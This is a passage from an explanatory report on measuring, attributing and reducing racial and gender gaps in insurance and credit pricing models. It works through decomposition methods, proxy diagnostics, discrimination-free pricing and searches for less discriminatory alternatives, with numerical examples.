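| USAA Casualty | 0.090 | 0.008 | 0.07 | 11.5% | Yes |
| Garrison Property and Casualty | 0.087 | 0.008 | 0.10 | 7.8% | No |

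At every company, the change is about 0.09 times the race coefficient. This follows from the formula because the companies quoted prices in essentially the same ZIP codes, so the regression of race on area claims is practically the same for all of them. The 34 changes therefore provide almost no information beyond the 34 racial gaps the audit had already measured.

The percentage change differs between companies because it is the change divided by each company's original claims coefficient, which has little to do with proxies. A company whose quotes follow local claims only loosely is therefore more likely to exceed 10%. The rule flags USAA Casualty, which has one of the smallest racial gaps in the audit, at 9.5%, but not Metropolitan Group, which has a gap of 32%.

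Average claims, the flagged variable, are also an odd thing to call a proxy, because they are the closest thing to a measure of cost in the public data and come from the state, not from any insurer's price formula. Their coefficient changes when race is added because quotes are higher in minority areas for reasons the regression leaves out. An insurer cannot learn from the test which of its own rating factors those are.

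## Dividing a gap among variables and acting on the result

In the $60 life insurance example, the credit penalty passes the variable test even though it accounts for half the gap. An insurer that wants to explain or reduce a gap instead needs to know how many dollars each input adds to it. Statisticians have several ways to calculate these amounts, and the results can differ widely for the same prices.

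### Ways to split the $60

The simplest method is to add the two inputs, the risk index and the credit penalty, to the regression one at a time and record how far the gap falls at each step. Adding the risk index first reduces the gap from $60 to $24, so the index accounts for $36 and the penalty for the remaining $24. Adding the penalty first reduces the gap to $16.50, so the penalty accounts for $43.50 and the index for $16.50. The inputs are correlated, so whichever is added first captures part of the other's effect.

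The Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition does not depend on the order. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a version in 1955, and the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder applied the idea to wages in 1973. It multiplies each input's coefficient by the difference between the groups' averages, which is 10 points for the risk index and 15 for the credit penalty:

**gap = (3 × 10) + (2 × 15) + unexplained part = $30 + $30 + $0**

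If agents add $20 to every Black customer's premium, the gap is $80 and the unexplained part is $20. To calculate this split correctly, the analyst has to use the coefficients from a regression that includes race. The regression without race gave coefficients of $3.18 and $2.40, which would attribute $68 to the two inputs and only $12 to the agents.

If an input has a different effect in each group, the split depends on which group's rate is used. Suppose underwriters charge White customers $2 per credit penalty point and Black customers $3, and the average penalties are 20 and 35 points. The average credit charge is then $40 for White customers and $105 for Black customers, a gap of $65. At the White rate, the 15-point difference explains $30 of the gap and leaves $35 unexplained. At the Black rate, it explains $45 and leaves $20. The White rate is usually the better choice for a discrimination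 test, because the unexplained $35 is the average amount Black customers would save if they got the same terms as White customers.

The economist Jonah Gelbach published a related method in 2016 for analysts who have already accepted some controls. It multiplies each additional input's coefficient by the difference between groups in that input, holding the accepted controls fixed. With no accepted controls, it also attributes $30 to each input. If a regulator accepts the risk index as a control, the remaining gap is $24, and the credit penalty accounts for all of it.

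Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 to share a payoff among cooperating players. Each input gets the average of its credit over every possible order of the inputs. With two orders, the risk index gets (36 + 16.50) / 2 = $26.25 and the penalty gets $33.75.

An insurer can also remove an input, refit the price formula and measure the new gap. Suppose half the customers are Black, and expected claims rise by exactly $3 per index point and $2 per penalty point. Across all customers, the penalty rises by about 0.54 points for each index point. Without the penalty, the refitted formula therefore charges $3 + $2 × 0.54 = $4.08 per index point. Removing the penalty eliminates only $19.20 of the gap, leaving $40.80.

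| Method | Risk index | Credit penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the risk index first | $36.00 | $24.00 | $60 |
| Add the credit penalty first | $16.50 | $43.50 | $60 |
| Shapley values | $26.25 | $33.75 | $60 |
| Coefficient × group difference | $30.00 | $30.00 | $60 |
| Remove the input and refit | $10.56 | $19.20 | $29.76 |

The $30 figure is the most useful for describing the current formula, because the gap would fall by that amount if the insurer gave everyone the same credit penalty and changed nothing else. The $19.20 figure is better for predicting what would happen if the insurer stopped using credit data. An insurer should choose the method before it sees the results, because the credit penalty's share of the gap ranges from $19.20 to $43.50 depending on the method, and an insurer defending its use of credit data would prefer the low end.

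### Interactions and correlated inputs

A machine-learning model made of hundreds of decision trees has no coefficients to multiply, and the effect of one input can depend on another. Suppose a model adds $100 only for customers with both a high risk index and poor credit, a group that includes 10% of White customers and 30% of Black customers. The resulting average gap is $20. Giving everyone either good credit or a low risk index would eliminate the gap, so the two effects, measured separately, add up to $40. Shapley values assign $10 to each input. These amounts sum to the gap, but the equal split is a convention because neither input produces a gap without the other.

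To calculate Shapley values for such a model, software has to predict prices as if some inputs were missing. It can fill in a missing input with values from randomly chosen customers, but this creates impossible people, such as a 19-year-old with 20 years of driving experience. The training data include no one like that, so the model's price means little. The software can instead fill in values that are typical of customers with the same known inputs. This avoids impossible people but can assign part of the gap to an input that the model does not use. For example, if a model uses income but not ZIP code, a customer's ZIP code still helps predict their income and therefore their price, so ZIP code is assigned part of the gap.

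The amount of calculation also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Twenty inputs have more than two quintillion possible orders, so software usually estimates Shapley values from a sample of orders. When inputs are closely correlated, different versions of a model may rely on different ones, even if the predictions barely change. An insurer can check for this by refitting the model several times on different samples and comparing how each version divides the gap.

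### A diagnostic from credit scoring

*The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2022; published in *Management Science*, January 2026) introduces a diagnostic that works with any kind of model, without refitting. The analyst gives every applicant the same value for one input, recalculates the model's decisions and repeats the significance test for a difference between groups. If the difference is no longer significant for at least one value, the input is a "candidate variable" for causing the disparity.

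They tried the diagnostic on 1,000 German consumer loans, testing for differences by gender instead of race. Among the borrowers, 35% of the 310 women and 28% of the 690 men defaulted. When the models could not use gender, five of the six had no significant gap in predicted approvals, but the sixth, a neural network, did. A second version of the decision tree, trained with slightly different settings, also had a significant gap (p = 0.02).

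Six of the second tree's 14 inputs were candidates: loan length, credit history, loan purpose, savings, checking account status and whether the applicant had a telephone. The first five were significantly correlated with gender, default or both. Having a telephone was much less correlated with either, so an analyst looking only for inputs that predict gender could easily have missed it.

Hurlin and colleagues compared two ways to fix the tree. One was to give everyone the same value for a candidate variable, and the other was to remove the variable and refit. They measured accuracy by the AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random good borrower above a random defaulter. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The original tree had an AUC of 0.839. Where several fixed values passed the test, the table shows the most accurate:

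| Input | p-value with one value for everyone | AUC | p-value after removing and refitting | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 0.52 | 0.833 | 0.10 | 0.838 |
| Loan purpose | 0.09 | 0.822 | 0.03 | 0.780 |
| Savings | 0.52 | 0.821 | 0.03 | 0.713 |
| Credit history | 0.36 | 0.810 | 0.046 | 0.834 |
| Account status | 0.07 | 0.742 | 0.99 | 0.673 |
| Loan length | 0.43 | 0.741 | 0.65 | 0.802 |

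The tree still failed the test when refitted without loan purpose, savings or credit history. The results are mixed on whether fixing a variable's value works better than refitting without it, although Hurlin and colleagues conclude that it does. The tree refitted without the telephone variable passed the test and was slightly more accurate than the tree with that variable fixed. For loan length, refitting was much more accurate than fixing. Fixing the telephone variable did better on a second measure, which weights a loan to a defaulter twice as heavily as a rejected good borrower.

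The German models were tested on the same loans used to train them, which can make a model look more accurate than it would be for new applicants. A second experiment avoided this by testing models on 8,575 Taiwanese credit card customers whose data was not used in training. Two of these models also had a significant gender gap. For one of them, giving everyone the same value for an earlier payment made the gap no longer significant and reduced the AUC only from 0.770 to 0.767.

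For insurers, the diagnostic's main weakness is that it depends on a p-value and does not measure how much each input contributes. In the $60 example, fixing either input would leave a $30 gap. With enough customers, that gap would still be statistically significant, so the diagnostic would identify neither input even though together they produce the whole gap. An insurer could instead record the size of the gap after fixing each input, then try pairs of inputs.

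### Different by race, part of the gap, or a proxy

An analyst can reach three separate conclusions about an input, each of which needs different evidence:

| Finding | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The input differs by race | Each group's average for the input |
| The input contributes to the gap | Those averages and the input's effect on the price |
| The input works as a proxy | Claims data, to see how much of the input's power to predict claims comes from its correlation with race |

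An input can differ by race without affecting anyone's price. For example, an insurer may record customers' preferred language for its letters but never use it in pricing. An input can also contribute to a price gap without acting as a proxy for race. If customers with the same inputs have equal claims regardless of race, the credit penalty still adds $30 to the gap, but none of the penalty's weight comes from race.

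New York's request for "drivers of disparity" calls for the second finding, so the credit penalty is a driver whether or not it is a proxy. The risk index is also a driver because it too adds $30. A driver can be lawful in New York, because the insurer may have a legitimate reason to use it. Colorado's variable test is meant to produce the third finding, but it can miss a proxy because it uses prices instead of claims, as the $60 example showed.

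Some of the confusion comes from the word "proxy". Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, surveys earlier definitions and finds that they differ in whether they depend on statistical relationships, causes or intentions. A contract or regulation that bans "proxies" without defining the term could therefore refer to any of these.

In *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024) measure price differences and proxy effects separately. They calculate each customer's expected claims twice, once as a member of the protected group and once as a nonmember. They treat a price as free of proxy discrimination if it is a weighted average of these two figures, with the same weights for everyone, plus a constant. Their proxy measure is the share of price variation that the best-fitting price of this form cannot reproduce.

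One of their examples, put into dollars, has a single rating factor that runs from 0 to 1 and equals the chance that a customer belongs to the protected group. Expected claims are $50, plus $100 times the factor, plus another $100 for members of the group. A model that ignores group membership charges $50 plus $200 times the factor, because a higher factor also makes membership more likely:

| | Ignores group membership | Avoids the proxy effect |
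|---|---|---|
| Price | $50 + $200 × factor | $100 + $100 × factor |
| Proxy measure | 25% | 0% |
| Average price gap | $67 | $33 |
| Share of price variation that goes with group membership | 33% | 33% |

Removing the proxy effect halves the dollar gap but does not eliminate it, because the factor also predicts claims within each group. Lindholm and colleagues use Shapley values to divide the proxy measure among inputs. An insurer could use the result to learn which inputs act as proxies and how strongly, which it could not learn from a Shapley split of the price gap.

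### Justifying or removing an input

An insurer that has identified an input behind a gap can defend that input on cost grounds. If each point of the credit penalty goes with $2 in expected claims, the full $30 that the penalty adds to the gap is justified by cost. If each point goes with only $1, cost justifies $15, and the insurer could reduce the charge to $1 per point instead of removing the input. The gap would then fall from $60 to $45. New York's three steps include a search for a less discriminatory alternative even when the input is fully justified.

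Removing the input is easier to explain to the public and is the obvious choice if the input does not predict claims. But when the insurer refits the formula without it, much of its effect can shift to other inputs. In the $60 example, the charge per point on the risk index rose from $3 to $4.08 when the insurer removed the credit penalty. Within each racial group, the credit penalty rises by only 0.3 points per index point, which would justify a charge of $3.60. The other 48 cents arises because Black customers average higher on both measures, so customers with a higher index are more likely to be Black and have a high credit penalty.

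Removing a variable can even widen a gap. In the earlier variation where Black customers average 10 points lower on the risk index, the index offsets the credit penalty. If the insurer removed the index but kept the $2 charge for the penalty, a $30 gap would appear.

### Correcting predictions for the proxy effect

Pope and Sydnor proposed a way to keep a contested input but remove the part of its weight that comes from its correlation with race. The insurer first fits a claims model that includes race, so that each coefficient measures how the input predicts claims among people of the same race. It then calculates every customer's price with those coefficients but gives everyone the same average value for race. This preserves more of the model's accuracy than banning contested inputs does.

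Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, describe essentially the same procedure with a formula that works for any model:

**h(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d)**

The sum covers every group *d*. *μ(x, d)* is the expected claims cost of a customer in group *d* with characteristics *x*, and *P(d)* is the group's share of all customers. The corrected price therefore gives each group's costs the same weight for every customer. A model that ignores race in effect weights each group's costs by its share of customers with characteristics *x*. If 80% of customers with a high credit penalty are Black, that model gives Black customers' costs a weight of 80% when it sets the price for anyone with a high penalty.

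Their example uses gender and smoking, with invented health insurance claims data. Women are 85% of smokers, 30% of nonsmokers and 45% of all customers.

| | Women's claim rate | Men's claim rate | Rate ignoring gender | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 24.1% | 16.7% | 22.9% | 20.0% |
| Nonsmokers | 21.4% | 15.9% | 17.6% | 18.4% |

Smoking raises the claim rate by 2.7 percentage points for women and 0.7 points for men. A model that ignores gender estimates the effect at 5.3 points, because most smokers are women and women have a higher claim rate. The correction reduces the estimate to 1.6 points, between the figures for men and women.

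The corrected rates would bring in only enough money to pay for 110.77 of the 112 claims. The insurer could make up the difference by raising every price by about 1%, or by giving women a weight of 48.3% instead of 44.8%.

The effect on the $60 example depends on how much more Black customers cost than White customers with the same inputs. If half the customers are Black and a race-blind model charges $3 and $2 per point, the gaps are:

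| Extra claims of Black customers with the same inputs | Gap in race-blind prices | Gap in corrected prices | Gap in average claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| $20 | $60 | $52 | $72 |
| $100 | $60 | $21 | $121 |

If race adds no information about claims, there is no proxy effect and the correction changes nothing. Otherwise, the correction narrows the price gap in this example, but it also moves prices further from each group's average cost. In the middle row, Black customers cost $72 more than White customers but pay $52 more. The same happens in the smoking example. Women account for 53.6% of claims, but they pay 47.8% of premiums when the model ignores gender and 45.7% after the correction.

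An insurer could object, with some justification, that the correction violates the principle that prices should match costs, but a race-blind price doesn't match group costs either. Lawmakers who ban race as a rating factor have already decided that insurers may not charge for the part of the cost that only race predicts. The correction extends that decision to inputs that would recover the same information indirectly. It is less clear whether Colorado's definition requires the correction, because the definition allows outcomes that have a reasonable correlation with losses, and a proxy's correlation with losses is real even if it comes from the proxy's link to race.

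The correction can also increase an input's effect on the price. Lindholm and colleagues point out that if women had higher claims but smoked less than men, ignoring gender would make smoking look less risky than it is. The correction would then increase the charge for smoking. They do not present the method as a remedy for past injustice or as a legal definition of discrimination.

#### What the correction requires

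The insurer needs to know or estimate each customer's race to fit the model, but not to quote a price to a new customer. Most insurers would have to infer race, and random errors in the inferred labels would shrink the estimated cost difference between groups, making the correction too small. State bans on race as a rating factor might also prohibit this method, because the insurer would use race to choose the weights, even though no customer's price would depend on their own race.

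The method also needs data from every group for each combination of characteristics. If an insurer has no Black customers in a certain ZIP code, it cannot observe what Black customers would cost to insure there. It would have to assume that the difference between groups is the same there as elsewhere, or leave ZIP code out.

Life insurance adds a complication, because the price depends on the chance of death in each of many future years instead of a single year's expected claims. Lim, Xu and Zhou (2026), in *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance*, solve this by correcting the predicted death rate and then calculating the premium from it as usual. They predict the rate with a regression for the number of deaths in a group, which allows for how long its members were observed. For long-term care insurance, they do the same for the rate of each change between being healthy, disabled and dead.

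A price corrected for proxy discrimination can still fail a disparity regression. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, a 2022 paper by the group that developed the discrimination-free formula, presents a model that has no proxy discrimination but fails the three most common tests of fairness between groups. An insurer therefore needs to know which standard it must meet before choosing a remedy.

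### Searching for a model with a smaller gap

The remaining option is to look for another model that predicts about as well but produces a smaller gap. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) connects this search to the last step of a disparate-impact claim. On the strictest reading, an alternative must be "equally effective" and reduce the harm to the disadvantaged group. For an algorithm, that can mean equal accuracy and a smaller difference in selection rates. Such alternatives may exist because many models can be equally accurate overall while making different decisions about individuals, a property called model multiplicity.

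For example, the first German credit tree had an AUC of 0.887 and a p-value of 0.53 for the gender gap. Hurlin and colleagues changed the range of settings the software could try and produced another tree with almost the same AUC, 0.886, but a p-value of 0.004. A lender that built the second tree could have fixed the problem by changing the settings, without losing accuracy or removing an input.

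The search can cover different inputs, settings and types of model. A developer can also change what the model optimizes, so that training penalizes differences between groups as well as prediction errors. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Unlocking Fairness* (2024) reported preliminary results showing that this approach could reduce the gap in mortgage underwriting outcomes between White applicants and Black and Hispanic applicants by more than 13% without reducing accuracy. The FTC's 2007 attempt to build an alternative credit score was less successful, because the version with a much smaller racial gap lost much of its predictive power.

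#### What Upstart's monitor found

Relman Colfax, Upstart's monitor, also looked for proxies and for alternative models. The monitor found no evidence that any variable was a close proxy for a protected group, despite the approval gap for Black applicants, according to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024). These results are compatible because a variable can contribute to a gap without being a close proxy. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2021) noted that the monitor could not rule out proxies formed by several variables interacting in the model.

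In its third report, in 2022, Relman Colfax identified a model that would probably have been viable and less discriminatory. But Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was finished, so Relman Colfax recommended applying the same search to the new version. A model can easily change during a search that takes months, which is a reason to make the search part of building each new model.

The final round ended without agreement. The monitor proposed an alternative that would approve more applicants from disadvantaged groups, and Upstart rejected it, saying it would be less accurate. American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* quotes the monitor calling the issue "critical" and warning against requiring an alternative to perform exactly as well as the original on a chosen measure, regardless of uncertainty.

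The monitor's concern is justified, because measured accuracy varies from one sample to another. Suppose the current model has an AUC of 0.740 and the alternative has 0.738, with a standard error of 0.003 for the difference. That difference is too small to establish that the alternative is less accurate, yet a rule requiring exact equality would reject it. But a real loss of accuracy could also go undetected in a small sample. The parties could avoid both problems by agreeing before the search on the largest loss they would accept, then using an equivalence test to check whether the alternative's loss is within that limit.

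### Testing again after a change

An insurer can't predict the effect of a remedy from the original split of the gap, because refitting the model changes the weights of the other inputs. Removing the credit penalty was expected to reduce the gap by $30 but reduced it by $19.20. In the German data, three of the six refitted trees still had a significant gap, which an insurer would have missed if it had reported only that the input was removed.

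The new test has to include every outcome and every group, not only the one that failed. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 White and 1,000 Black applications, approves 900 of the White applicants and 800 of the Black applicants, and charges everyone $1.00 per $1,000 of cover. It then adopts a model that approves another 100 Black applicants at $2.00. The approval gap disappears, but the average premium for approved Black applicants rises to $1.11, which is 5.3% above the overall average of $1.06. The insurer now exceeds the premium threshold in Colorado's draft. The 100 applicants may still prefer an expensive offer to none, so failing the premium test does not necessarily mean that the remedy made things worse.

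The insurer should also test the final prices, not just the claims model behind them. Huang and Hooker cite research showing that a fair cost model does not guarantee fair prices, because companies may adjust prices according to what customers are willing to pay. If Black customers are less likely to switch insurers when prices rise, this adjustment could widen a gap that the corrected claims model had reduced.

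An insurer can get a first result before new customers apply by running last year's applications through the old and new models and comparing the gaps for the same people. If the insurer chose the new model from hundreds of candidates because it had the smallest measured gap, that gap is probably small partly by luck, so the comparison should use applications that weren't used to choose the model. The insurer would then need to repeat the test on actual decisions, since old applications cannot show how underwriters will respond to the new model or which customers will accept its prices.
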